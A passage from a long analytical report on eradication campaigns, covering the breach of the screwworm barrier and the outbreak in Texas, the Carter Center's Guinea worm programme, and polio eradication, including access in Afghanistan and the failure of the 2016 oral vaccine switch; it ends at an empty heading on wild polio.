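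Flies occasionally got past the barrier. In 2016 an outbreak in the Florida Keys killed more than 130 endangered deer. Officials ended it within about six months by releasing sterile flies, which was possible because the outbreak was small and the factory in Panama could supply them.

### How the barrier failed

Some accounts date the breach to 2022, while Gibbs dates the renewed outbreak in Panama and Costa Rica to 2023. Cases in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly reached Nicaragua, Honduras, Guatemala and southern Mexico in 2024. By September 2025 a case had been recorded in northern Mexico, less than 120 kilometres from Texas.

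There are several competing explanations:

- **Cattle movements:** traders, including smugglers, carried infested animals north. A lorry can cover in a day a distance that would take flies several generations.
- **Farming in the Darién:** settlers cleared forest and brought cattle into the barrier zone, giving the flies more animals to infest.
- **The COVID-19 pandemic:** restrictions disrupted inspections and other fieldwork.
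- **Weaker sterile flies:** factory-bred males may have become worse at competing for wild females.
- **Too little spare capacity:** even after the Panama factory increased production to about 100 million flies a week, it made only a fifth of what the Chiapas factory once could.

Cattle movements are the most convincing explanation for how fast screwworm spread through Central America. They are a weaker explanation for why Panama lost control in the first place, and new farms and missed inspections may have mattered more there. There is less evidence that the sterile flies had become weaker. Lack of capacity probably did not cause the breach, but it helps explain why a local failure spread across the continent.

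The joint commission survived several changes of government in both countries with its staff, factory and purpose intact, but the barrier still failed.

### The outbreak in Texas

On 3 June 2026 the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service confirmed screwworm in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. Its announcement, *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* (2026), quoted Under Secretary Dudley Hoskins as saying that the fly had been projected to arrive in 2025, based on models, and that the government's work had delayed its arrival.

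CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported 12 cases by mid-June, and High Plains Journal's *Texas confirms additional New World screwworm livestock cases* reported 42 by 29 July. Cases rose much faster in the autumn. Gibbs gives a total of 116 in early November, up nearly 55 per cent in a week. By 4 December the total was 218, with 163 in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona, according to Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026). Texas had 37 new cases in the final week of that period, its highest weekly number so far.

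These counts include only infested animals that someone found and reported, so they probably miss many cases in wildlife. Officials call a case "inactive" once the animal no longer needs treatment, even if flies remain nearby.

Fifty Texas counties are now wholly or partly under movement restrictions, and no port in the state has reopened to Mexican cattle. Texas Business Brief cites an estimate that the fly could cost the state's cattle industry $1.8 billion. The US government is releasing sterile flies and expanding its capacity to produce them. In 2025 it announced a $750 million factory in southern Texas, which will cost as much as running the old barrier in Panama for 50 years.

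### A finished task and a permanent guard

Countries could stop vaccinating against rinderpest because the virus no longer circulated anywhere. The remaining work, such as guarding laboratory stocks, keeping emergency vaccine and investigating suspicious outbreaks, costs little compared with vaccinating herds every year. International Animal Health cites an FAO estimate that eradication prevents $920 million a year in losses in Africa.

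The screwworm programme could never stop in the same way, because the fly still lived in South America and parts of the Caribbean. Even a good barrier is likely to fail eventually. A barrier with a 3 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50. Long success can also make failure more likely, because ranchers forget how to recognise the disease and governments close factories that seem unnecessary.

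The barrier was still a good investment. The present value of paying for it forever is about $500 million at a 3 per cent discount rate, well below what the outbreak could cost Texas alone. The mistake was to treat the barrier as the end of an eradication campaign and keep so little in reserve. A permanent barrier needs spare factories, trained inspectors and a plan for when it fails.

Eradicating the fly from South America would remove the need to guard a border, but it would be a huge task. Brazil alone has more than 200 million cattle, and a single unwilling government could let the fly survive and reinfest neighbouring countries.

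## Guinea worm, 1986 to now: a private organisation as host

Governments and international agencies ran the campaigns against malaria, smallpox and rinderpest, but a private organisation, the Carter Center in Atlanta, has led the campaign against Guinea worm since 1986. Former US president Jimmy Carter and his wife Rosalynn founded the center in 1982 to work on peace and health.

According to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026), human cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in 21 countries in 1986 to 10 in 2025. The 1986 figure is a rough estimate because few countries counted cases then. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) lists one case between January and April 2026, in a 29-year-old man in Ethiopia.

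### Breaking the worm's life cycle

Guinea worm larvae live in ponds and other still water, where tiny crustaceans called copepods eat them. After about 14 days inside a copepod, the larvae can infect a person who drinks the water. Stomach acid dissolves the copepod but not the larvae, which move into the body cavity, grow and mate. Ten to 14 months later, a female worm about a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. Water soothes the pain, so people often put the limb in a pond, where the worm releases thousands of larvae.

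There is no vaccine or drug, but several simple measures can break the cycle. A cloth filter strains out copepods, and a well keeps people from drinking pond water. The larvicide temephos, sold as Abate, kills copepods in the pond. Neighbours can bring water to patients, who can then stay out of the pond until someone has drawn out the worm. In principle, a village that protected its water completely for little more than a year could end transmission.

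The long incubation makes this harder. A worm may emerge at any time of year, and someone has to respond before the patient reaches the water, so a team cannot visit a village and leave as vaccinators can. The campaign therefore trained villagers as volunteers. *Participating in eradication* (Roberts, 2023) describes how they searched houses, recorded cases, taught neighbours to use filters and extracted worms. Nigeria required its volunteers to read and write, while Ghana found illiterate volunteers just as reliable. Among the Yoruba in Nigeria, volunteers reported cases more accurately than local government staff did.

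Villages also made their own rules. Women in Ghana fined anyone who entered the pond with an open sore, and villages in Burkina Faso created the post of "chief of the pond". When a local official in north-west Nigeria refused to act on an outbreak, the villagers posted their own guards.

### What the Carter Center does

CDC started the campaign in 1980, and its deputy director, Donald Hopkins, led the lobbying for the World Health Assembly's first resolution on Guinea worm in 1986. Hopkins later moved to the Carter Center and was still contributing to its newsletter in 2026.

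Health ministries run the national programmes and manage the volunteers. WHO certifies countries as free of the worm, and UNICEF and CDC are also partners. The Carter Center provides advisers, research and coordination, and it can shift staff towards a problem. Its technical help in Cameroon rose from 14 person-months in 2022 to 65.5 in 2024 as infections there increased, according to its newsletter, *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026). The newsletter publishes each country's cases month by month, with the number that health workers contained. Every issue ends with a request for new addresses, because government officials change so often.

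The Center's value as a host was clearest in Nigeria, which had 653,620 cases in 1988, more than any other country. Progress stalled in the 1990s. In 1998 the country was moving from military to civilian rule, the health ministry was relocating from Lagos to Abuja, and the national programme was short of money and badly organised. That year Emmanuel Miri, a Nigerian doctor who had joined the Center in 1996, became its country representative and reorganised the programme's supervision. Nigeria had its last locally acquired case in 2008, and Miri stayed until 2026.

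Jimmy Carter also recruited Yakubu Gowon, a former military ruler of Nigeria, to press officials and villages to act. Amadou Toumani Touré, who had handed Mali over to an elected government in 1992, did similar work in French-speaking Africa. Few health advisers could have enlisted former heads of state. The Center calls Gowon's work "highly effective", but it is judging its own initiative, and Miri's reorganisation, which began at the same time, may explain some of the progress. Hopkins believes that national political will "can't be bought or imported".

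The money comes from foundations, companies and governments. In 2012 the Gates Foundation, the president of the United Arab Emirates and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation in London together pledged about $40 million. The chemical company BASF donates Abate. An election in one country is unlikely to end all this support, but the programme depends heavily on a few large donors, and no government is obliged to replace them if they stop giving.

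### The 1995 ceasefire in Sudan

By the mid-1990s Sudan had about half of the world's reported cases, and its government had been fighting southern rebels since 1983. Carter went there in March 1995 and negotiated a ceasefire for health work between President Omar al-Bashir's government, John Garang's Sudan People's Liberation Army and a rival southern faction led by Riek Machar. The ceasefire was meant to last two months, but the parties extended it to nearly six. Each side accused the other of violations.

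Health workers used the time to find villages with Guinea worm, hand out cloth filters and train local people. They also vaccinated children against measles and polio and treated people for river blindness, another parasitic disease. Sudan reported about 65,000 Guinea worm cases in 1995 and nearly 119,000 in 1996. Much of the increase probably came from counting cases in places that health workers had not been able to reach before.

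Six months was too short to stop transmission, because many people already infected would not develop a blister until after the ceasefire ended. Smallpox teams could sometimes contain an outbreak with a few weeks' access, but a short truce in the Guinea worm campaign was most useful for setting up measures that could continue without outsiders, such as distributing filters and training volunteers.

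The war continued until a peace agreement in January 2005, but the programme went ahead where it could. The part of the country that is now Sudan had its last confirmed locally acquired case in 2002. In the south, displaced people received filter straws for drinking, which they could wear around their necks. People fleeing the war still carried the worm abroad. Roberts reports that in 2001 Ethiopia recorded 19 imported cases and Kenya eight, and WHO's maps show many infected people travelling from Sudan to both countries.

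Peace let health workers search much more of the south, and Sudan's reported cases rose from about 5,600 in 2005 to 20,600 in 2006, then fell quickly. South Sudan had about 1,000 cases in 2011, the year it became independent. Another civil war began there in December 2013, but the programme kept going and reported no cases in 2017. It has found some since. In 2025 the country reappointed its programme director, who had been in the job for 19 years, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #324* (2025).

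Southern Sudan came near the end of the sequence because of war, not by plan. The delay did less damage than the malaria campaign's delay in tropical Africa because the tools stayed effective. Copepods could not become resistant to a cloth filter the way mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. By 2005 many other countries had stopped transmission, and southern Sudan had ten years' experience of eradication work. But hundreds of thousands of people there had caught the disease in the meantime.

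### Infections in dogs

For its first 25 years the campaign treated Guinea worm as a human disease. Doctors had reported infected dogs before, but specialists thought the reports were mistaken or the dogs had caught occasional infections from people. A WHO report in 1990 found no evidence that animals could pass the worm to humans. It argued that dogs were unlikely to swallow copepods, because lapping disturbs the water and drives them away.

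In 2010 Chad found human cases after seeming free of the disease for ten years. Investigators then found worms in dogs, and by 2012 genetic tests had confirmed they were Guinea worms. Dogs seemed to be catching them by eating raw fish or fish guts containing larvae, rather than by lapping water. People could also catch the worm from undercooked fish, so filtering their water would not fully protect them.

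The discovery came late partly because the campaign had been so successful. WHO's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* (2026) explains that cases fell by 99.9 per cent between 1986 and 2010, so there seemed little need to research the parasite's biology or better tests. The malaria campaign had cut back its research for a similar reason.

Workers now ask villagers to tie up dogs and cats and bury fish waste. In 2025, people in 777 high-risk villages in Chad tied up their animals. Teams also use far more Abate than before, but in a July 2025 survey of 21 water bodies in four Chadian villages, it reduced copepods by only about 65 per cent for roughly 14 days. Larvae take about that long to become infectious, so missed or late treatments can let the cycle continue.

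Wild animals are a harder problem because people can't tether them. Ethiopia has found the worm in baboons since 2013, and South Sudan has found it in genets and wildcats. These small predators often live near villages and camps, so burying fish waste may help prevent their infections too. Nobody knows whether they could sustain transmission without infected people or dogs.

### Coups and insecurity in Mali and Chad

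Mali had 16,060 human cases in 34 districts in 1991, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #325* (2025). Mali has reported no human cases since 2023, and in 2025 it found infected animals in only four districts. Soldiers overthrew its government in 2012, 2020 and 2021. In Chad, President Idriss Déby died in April 2021 after visiting troops who were fighting rebels, and the army put his son in power instead of following the constitution.

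The change of leader in Chad did the programme little visible harm. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports that infections in dogs fell by 92 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The people running the work also stayed. Ouakou Tchindebet in Chad and Cheick Oumar Coulibaly in Mali both helped write a genetic study of the worm published in 2020, and were coordinating their national programmes in 2026.

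| Country, 2025 | Human cases | Infected animals | High-risk villages that teams could reach | Reward for a human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 | 100% | $162 |
| Chad | 4 | 146 | 100% | up to $89 |
| Angola | 0 | 70 | 100% | $55 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 | 76% | $360 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 5 | 89% | $34 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 | 100% | $67 |

Mali's main problem is armed groups in the countryside. Its programme could reach 89 per cent of affected places in 2024 and 76 per cent in 2025. In April 2026 the Carter Center called for "150 Days of Safety" in the four remaining districts between June and November, the months in which 15 of the 17 infections in 2025 occurred. But as in Sudan, one season of access would probably not be enough.

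Mali eliminated trachoma, an eye infection, as a public health problem, including in insecure parts of the same regions. The Carter Center credits strong national leadership and help from charities. The comparison is a little unfair to the Guinea worm programme, which has to reach zero cases.

Insecurity also explains only part of the remaining problem. Of the 684 infected animals found in 2025, 662 were in the four countries where teams could reach every high-risk village, although the count may miss more infections in war zones than elsewhere.

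### Reports, rewards and missed infections

National programmes pay people who report a case, as the smallpox campaign did. Mali and South Sudan pay the full reward for a human case only if the patient has stayed out of the water, which gives people a reason to report early. In 2025, South Sudan checked 696,680 reports of possible human cases, 99 per cent of them within a day, and found that two were Guinea worm.

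This huge search still misses infections. Scientists have sequenced part of the DNA of more than 20,000 worms, most from dogs in Chad. If surveillance were complete, many new worms should be the offspring of known ones, but such close relationships are rare. The scientists conclude that every affected country is missing some infections. A blood-test study of 800 dogs in Chad also suggests that infections are being missed. It found signs of exposure even in puppies and in adult dogs thought to be uninfected, though some results may be false positives caused by related parasites. Health workers also can't always contain the cases they find, and in 2025 they contained only four of the ten human cases.

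### Certification and the moving target date

To be certified free of Guinea worm, a country that had the disease must go three full calendar years without a locally acquired human case or an animal infection. It also needs a working national surveillance system. The government submits its evidence, a WHO team visits, and an independent commission advises WHO on whether to certify. WHO has certified 200 countries, areas and territories.

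Sudan may well be free of the worm but remains uncertified, because war prevents the inspection and has weakened surveillance in seven states. Certification can also be wrong or become outdated. WHO certified Cameroon in 2007, but the worm reappeared near the border with Chad in 2019. In 2025 Cameroon had almost two-thirds of the world's known infections, all in one district. WHO declared the disease endemic in Cameroon again in April 2026, after more than three years of local transmission. Reversing a certification is embarrassing, but it makes other certifications easier to trust.

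The World Health Assembly first aimed to eradicate Guinea worm by 1995. Later targets were 2009, 2015 and 2020, and in 2019 WHO moved the date to 2030. War and lack of money caused most of the earlier delays, while infections in animals were a major reason for the latest one. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* says that the target "still feels some distance away".

Under the present rules, WHO cannot formally declare Guinea worm eradicated by 2030. Even if the last infection occurred in December 2026, the affected countries would need to stay free of infection from 2027 through 2029. WHO would then have to certify them and monitor the whole world for another three years, so it could not declare eradication before 2033.

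In one model, Chad could end infections in dogs before 2030 if people keep tying them up and using Abate properly. In another, by the Carter Center and a Gates Foundation institute, the last infections there could continue until about 2050 without new tools, which is after the Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045.

### Did the campaign redefine eradication?

Roberts argues that the campaign created a new kind of eradication, "participatory more than top-down", in which villagers did much of the essential work. The campaign treated Guinea worm mainly as a problem of development and clean water in the 1980s, then of primary health care and behaviour, then of refugees and nomads, and finally of animals.

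The evidence for the villagers' role is good, but Roberts makes the campaign sound more bottom-up than it was. Villagers could not negotiate a ceasefire, sequence worms or supply Abate. The campaign also moved from wells to filters partly because of poverty. Roberts notes that international funding for water projects declined in the 1990s, and filters left much of the work to families whose governments had not given them safe water. Much of the local detail comes from the memoir of one Nigerian physician, so it may not be typical of other countries.

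Roberts also suggests that pressure from the campaign pushed the worm into a new host, and people in Chad said dogs had not had the disease before. But worms from dogs and people belong to the same populations, and nobody had systematically checked dogs until the outbreak. The campaign may only have discovered an old route of infection once human cases became rare.

The formal goal now requires countries to eliminate infections in animals as well as people. In October 2025, however, a task force chaired by a Carter Center vice-president advised programmes to aim first for zero human infections. This order makes sense if work on dogs continues at full strength. But if donors treat zero human infections as the final goal, people will be at risk of catching the worm again from the same ponds and fish.

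### After Jimmy Carter

Carter died on 29 December 2024, aged 100. The campaign has not obviously weakened since. The World Health Assembly passed a new resolution in 2025 calling for political and financial support, and the Carter Center opened an office in Angola at the start of 2026. Adam Weiss, director of the Center's Guinea worm programme, told Associated Press (2026) that the staff still think about Carter's legacy and his push to reach zero cases. Carter's grandson Jason chairs the Center's board.

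Human cases fell from 15 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, but this is weak evidence of how the campaign is doing without Jimmy Carter. The worm takes 10 to 14 months to emerge, so most of the people who fell ill in 2025 caught it while he was alive. He had also been in hospice care since February 2023, which gave the Carter Center time to adjust before he died.

The harder test is whether the Center can still get a president's attention. The task force was particularly worried about weak political support in Cameroon and Angola. Angola's health minister opened the country's first annual programme review in February 2026, and in May the health ministers of Angola, Chad and the Central African Republic attended a Guinea worm meeting in Geneva. Cameroon sent only a department director, but its infections in the first four months of 2026 were 65 per cent lower than a year earlier, after it stepped up work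 in the affected villages.

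## Polio, 1988 to now: access, missed deadlines and falling funds

Polio is a viral disease that can permanently paralyse a child within days. The virus enters through the mouth, multiplies in the gut and leaves in faeces, so it spreads most easily where sanitation is poor. Most infected people never feel ill. Wild poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others.

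In 1988, when the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, the disease was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year in about 125 countries. Wild poliovirus type 2 was certified eradicated in 2015 and type 3 in 2019 (Jorba, Diop and colleagues, 2019, *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*). Wild type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Health workers use two kinds of vaccine. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened viruses. It is cheap, and volunteers can give it as drops in a child's mouth. It also protects the gut, where the virus multiplies. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot cause polio. It prevents paralysis but does less to stop infected children from passing the virus on.

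### Six partners and an oversight board

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) has six main partners. WHO coordinates the technical work, UNICEF buys vaccine and works with communities, and CDC supplies laboratory and field experts. Rotary International, a network of business and professional clubs, began raising money for polio vaccination in 1985, three years before governments committed themselves. The Gates Foundation later became a major donor, and Gavi, which pays for routine vaccines in poorer countries, joined in 2019. National health ministries run the campaigns.

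A Polio Oversight Board approves the strategy and budget. The members at its September 2025 meeting came from the Gates Foundation, Gavi, Rotary, WHO, UNICEF, Saudi Arabia and the European Commission, and none came from CDC (Polio Oversight Board minutes, 2025). The partnership can lose a member and keep meeting, which is an advantage over a programme with one host. But with so many partners, it is hard to say who is responsible when a plan fails.

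### The dates that passed

| Plan | Date for stopping wild polio | Wild cases worldwide that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 resolution | 2000 | 719 |
| 2001–2005 | 2002 | 1,918 |
| 2004–2008 | 2005 | 1,979 |
| 2010–2012 | 2012 | 223 |
| 2013–2018 | 2014 | 359 |
| 2022–2026 | 2023 | 12 |

In October 2024 the Oversight Board extended the latest strategy to 2029. The targets are now to certify the end of wild polio by 2027 and the end of type 2 outbreaks caused by the oral vaccine by 2029. The 2027 date depended on stopping the spread of wild polio by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

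Missed deadlines did not end the polio campaign, although they had helped end the malaria campaign. Rotary and the Gates Foundation kept funding the polio work, and the vaccine did not lose its effectiveness as DDT had. A near deadline makes it easier to ask for money. But a programme that always expects to finish in two or three years has little reason to invest in slower work such as clinics and sanitation.

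### Pauses in fighting, from El Salvador to Gaza

In 1985, during El Salvador's civil war, UNICEF's director, James Grant, persuaded President José Napoleón Duarte to allow a pause for vaccination, and the Catholic Church carried the proposal to the guerrillas. Both sides stopped fighting on three days that year, and health workers vaccinated about 250,000 children against polio and other diseases. These "days of tranquillity" took place every year until the war ended in 1992.

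A one-day pause in fighting suits the oral vaccine because each child needs only a few drops and the next dose can wait a month. Neither army has to give up territory or recognise the other, and families on both sides benefit. Negotiators later arranged similar pauses in Lebanon, Sri Lanka, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and elsewhere. Polio teams mostly need several short visits, whereas Guinea worm workers used the six-month Sudan ceasefire of 1995 to train villagers.

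In Gaza, laboratories found type 2 poliovirus in sewage collected in June 2024. In August doctors confirmed that it had paralysed a baby boy, the territory's first polio case in 25 years. Israel and Hamas agreed to pause fighting for part of each day in one area at a time, and between 1 and 12 September health workers vaccinated about 559,000 children under ten. In the second round, in October, bombardment and evacuations delayed vaccination in the north, the pause there covered a smaller area than in the first round, and teams missed thousands of children.

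Neighbouring governments can also vaccinate on the same days, so that travelling families are less likely to miss every round. In 1995, 18 countries in the Middle East, the Caucasus and Central Asia began doing this. They included Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had been at war until 1994.

Pakistan and Afghanistan still coordinate in this way. Between September 2024 and July 2025 they synchronised four large campaigns, according to the Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025). In 2024, 22 per cent of Pakistan's cases and 32 per cent of Afghanistan's were in border districts, so neither country can eradicate polio alone.

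### Afghanistan before and after August 2021

When the Taliban first governed Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001, they let vaccinators work and observed pauses in the fighting. As insurgents after 2001, they often did the same. Their leaders issued letters of support that vaccinators could show at checkpoints, although local commanders did not always honour these letters.

In May 2018 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in areas they controlled, mainly in the south. They suspected that people going door to door and marking houses could be gathering information for air strikes. In April 2019 they banned all WHO and Red Cross work in their territory. They let WHO return that September, but vaccinators could work only in health centres. House-to-house teams could not reach about 3 million children, and Afghanistan's wild polio cases rose from 21 in 2018 to 56 in 2020.

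The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and within about two months agreed to a nationwide vaccination campaign. It began in November and reached about 8.5 million children, more than 2 million of them in places that vaccinators had been unable to reach for over three years. The war was over, so the fear of air strikes mattered less, and one authority now controlled both sides of the old front line. The programme's Afghan staff and its UN partners were still in place. But the work remained dangerous, and in February 2022 gunmen killed eight vaccinators in the north in one day.

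In June 2024 the authorities allowed a house-to-house campaign across the country, the first in about five years. Access narrowed again in September, when they suspended vaccination. When it resumed in October, parents had to bring children to a mosque or another fixed site.

The director of Afghanistan's polio operations centre told the Independent Monitoring Board in 2025 that the government would not permit house-to-house work in the south. He said employing women there would have "negative consequences". Yet women are usually the only vaccinators who can enter a home and ask about a newborn or a sleeping child. Without them, teams do not know which children they have missed. The board estimates that teams reach at most 70–80 per cent of children in the south. By the simple herd-immunity formula, roughly 83 per cent of the population must be immune for polio to die out, and one round of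 vaccination does not make every vaccinated child immune.

In the east, the same government allows much more. Teams there cover two or three houses at a time, keep logbooks of missed children and work closely with provincial officials. The board found that the national government limited similar local arrangements in the south. Some partners also told the board that authorities had arrested vaccination teams.

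The change of regime gave the programme access it had lacked for three years, but then left it dependent on one government's rules. Previously, when rebels imposed a ban in one district, the programme could still negotiate with other commanders. GPEI also had little leverage, because stopping payments would mostly have hurt children. The Independent Monitoring Board complains that money keeps arriving "no matter how badly the programme is run".

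### A boycott in Nigeria and killings in Pakistan

In 2003, several northern Nigerian states suspended polio vaccination, although the country was not at war. Some political and religious leaders claimed that the vaccine contained HIV or drugs that made girls infertile. Many people were already suspicious of Western medicine because Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano during a 1996 meningitis epidemic, and 11 children had died in the trial. The US invasion of Iraq added to the distrust.

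Most of the states soon resumed vaccination, but Kano held out until July 2004, when officials accepted vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Governor Ibrahim Shekarau had his daughter vaccinated in public. By then the virus was spreading abroad. Because a few state governors had suspended vaccination, strains from Nigeria reached about 20 polio-free countries over the next few years, and outbreaks in Yemen and Indonesia paralysed hundreds of children.

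Villagers' trust took longer to repair. Adepoju (2026), in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built*, describes a household head in Bauchi State who thought the foreign vaccine might be meant to reduce the population. A community organiser, Rabi'u Baswua, asked an Islamic leader from a nearby community to talk to him. After several days, the family accepted the vaccine.

In Pakistan, the United States made the problem worse. In 2011 the CIA used a doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad to try to get DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. After newspapers exposed the scheme, militant leaders could truthfully say that a vaccination drive had been used for spying. In June 2012 a commander in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination until American drone strikes stopped. Sustained attacks on polio teams began that December, and Pakistan had 306 polio cases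 in 2014. Militants have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards there since the 1990s.

The White House promised in 2014 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. A health programme that works in enemy territory needs this separation from intelligence work as much as it needs money.

Police escorts protect vaccinators but also make them look like part of the state. In southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province where most of Pakistan's recent cases have occurred, the programme tried local influencers and fewer visible guards. Officials told the monitoring board that this reached 83 per cent of previously missed children in the areas where it was tried. More than 100,000 children in the south of the province were still out of reach in mid-2025. But only about 1.2 million of Pakistan's 45.4 million target children face direct security constraints, so violence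 does not explain why the virus persists in cities such as Karachi and Lahore.

### Paralysis, sewage and certification

Polio is harder to detect than smallpox, which searchers could recognise by its rash, because most polio infections have no visible signs. Only about one in 200 infections with type 1 poliovirus causes paralysis, and about one in 2,000 with type 2. If 500 people catch type 1, there is an 8 per cent chance that nobody will be paralysed. For type 2 the chance is 78 per cent.

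Health workers therefore look for every child under 15 whose limbs suddenly become weak and floppy, whatever the cause. They collect two stool samples at least a day apart, usually within two weeks of the first symptoms, and send them to a laboratory. Some children develop this kind of paralysis for reasons other than polio, so a working system should find at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children, and if a district reports none, its health workers are probably not looking. The smallpox commissions used chickenpox reports as a similar check.

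Sewage testing can find the virus before anyone is paralysed. Pakistan has 127 sampling sites, which produced 608 positive samples in 2025, when the country had 31 cases. Scientists can also estimate how long a virus has gone unnoticed, because about 1 per cent of one section of its genes changes each year. In 2016 Nigeria found wild polio in Borno, where the Islamist group Boko Haram controlled much of the countryside. The virus's closest known relative dated from 2011, so it had been spreading undetected for about five years.

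WHO certifies regions, rather than individual countries, as free of wild poliovirus. An independent commission must find that the region has had at least three years without the virus, with good surveillance throughout. The Americas were certified in 1994, the Western Pacific in 2000, Europe in 2002, South-East Asia in 2014 and Africa in 2020. Only WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, which includes Afghanistan and Pakistan, is not yet certified. Certifying by region gives neighbours a reason to press one another, but a country that eliminates the virus early may wait many years for recognition.

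Wild polio can still return to a region that has been certified free of it. The virus spread from Pakistan to Malawi in 2021 and then to Mozambique, but Africa kept its certification because the virus had come from outside and health workers stopped it.

### The board that criticises its own programme

GPEI's Independent Monitoring Board began work in 2010. Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer of England, chairs it. The board questions ministers and programme managers, analyses the programme's data itself and publishes its reports without showing GPEI a draft.

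In 2023 the board concluded that the programme would miss both of its main goals for that year: stopping wild polio and stopping outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus. Managers were still describing the campaign as almost finished, but it missed both goals. The board also compared each local vaccination round in Pakistan with the previous round in the same place. Over the five years to May 2025, 48 per cent were worse than the one before. Managers are supposed to learn from each round, but this result is close to what one would expect if they had learned nothing.

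The board's members know the programme well, partly because some used to help run it. Tom Frieden directed CDC, and Ala Alwan was WHO's regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean. That makes the board less independent than a panel of outsiders, but it has still criticised the programme. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* reports the board's 2025 judgement that traditional methods were giving diminishing returns after 37 years and $22 billion.

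The board has no power over budgets or staff. GPEI publicly welcomed the 2025 report, and in December Donaldson presented its findings to the Oversight Board, which could accept or ignore them. Even so, the report gave donors and governments a warning that was independent of the people asking them for money. Neither the malaria campaign nor Joint Programme 15 had anything like it.

### The vaccine switch of 2016

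Very rarely, the weakened viruses in the oral vaccine cause paralytic polio in a vaccinated child or a close contact. Where many children are unvaccinated, the viruses can also spread from child to child for months and change until they are as dangerous as wild virus. To end all polio, the programme must therefore eventually stop using the oral vaccine.

Type 2 was the obvious part of the oral vaccine to remove first, because nobody had found the wild type 2 virus since 1999. Vaccine-derived type 2 viruses, however, accounted for more than 97 per cent of the 686 cases caused by circulating vaccine-derived viruses since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). Every country using the three-type vaccine was to replace it with one containing only types 1 and 3 during the same two weeks in April 2016. If one country had continued to use type 2, its vaccine virus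 could have spread to neighbouring countries where newborns no longer had gut immunity to type 2. Countries also had to add at least one dose of the injected vaccine to their routine schedules.

In all, 155 countries and territories made the switch. Roland Sutter, then at WHO, wrote an article titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. Eight years later, in a formal evaluation for GPEI, he and Natalia Molodecky concluded that "the switch was a failure" (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*).

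The programme had set sensible conditions in advance, but it did not meet several of them:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks | The virus was still spreading in some places, partly undetected |
| Routine vaccination rises 10 per cent a year in high-risk areas | Little progress |
| Enough injected vaccine for all countries | Shortages delayed its introduction |
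| High type 2 immunity everywhere | Gaps remained in critical areas |
| Enough type 2 vaccine in reserve for outbreaks | The stockpile was too small |
| Countries destroy leftover three-type vaccine | Several still had some more than three months later |

There were warnings at the time. *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2* (Diop, Asghar and colleagues, 2017) lists five countries with type 2 outbreaks in 2015. WHO's vaccine advisers had said they would consider delaying the switch only if the risk of continued spread still looked high that October, and they kept to the planned date. Reviews soon after the switch found that the programme had largely met its conditions.

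Forecasts had pointed towards zero outbreaks four years after the switch (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020, *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*). For two years the results looked good. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their outbreaks with large campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. There were 84 cases in seven countries in the third year, 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and more than 1,000 in the fifth. By 2024 the total had passed 3,300 cases in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks.

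The best way to stop a type 2 outbreak was to give children type 2 oral vaccine, but the vaccine could start another outbreak if teams missed too many children. Of 26 separate type 2 strains that emerged in the Congo, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. In *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) warned that a timid response using too little vaccine also carried a high risk of uncontrolled outbreaks. Some countries then waited for a new, more stable type 2 vaccine while the virus spread. In the fourth year, for 44 per cent of detections, the next campaign in the area came more than three months after headquarters knew about the virus.

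The evaluation compares the 3,300 cases with 318 in roughly the six years before the switch, and describes a tenfold increase. This somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the old vaccine would have kept paralysing children too. By the evaluators' figures, the old vaccine directly caused 200–400 cases of paralysis a year, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 per cent of such cases to type 2. Over eight years, that would be perhaps 600–1,200 cases, plus about 400 from outbreaks at the earlier rate. On this rough count, the switch still at least doubled the number of children paralysed by type 2.

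Molodecky and Sutter put most of the blame on the poor response to outbreaks, and on leaders who did not recognise how serious the problem had become. But the programme had also removed its protection against type 2 before showing that it could stop an outbreak without that protection. Each year afterwards, more children were born with no gut immunity to type 2, so the mistake became harder to correct. In the rinderpest campaign, by contrast, each country stopped vaccinating when it was ready and then had to pass further tests.

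The evaluation recommends a different order for removing types 1 and 3. The programme should first confirm that wild polio is gone and show that it can end vaccine-derived outbreaks within six months of them becoming persistent. Low-risk regions could then stop first. The evaluators also want the programme to define failure in advance and ask critics to prepare a plan B. They think meeting these conditions will take at least five years of maximum effort.

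### Wild polio from 2020 to 2026

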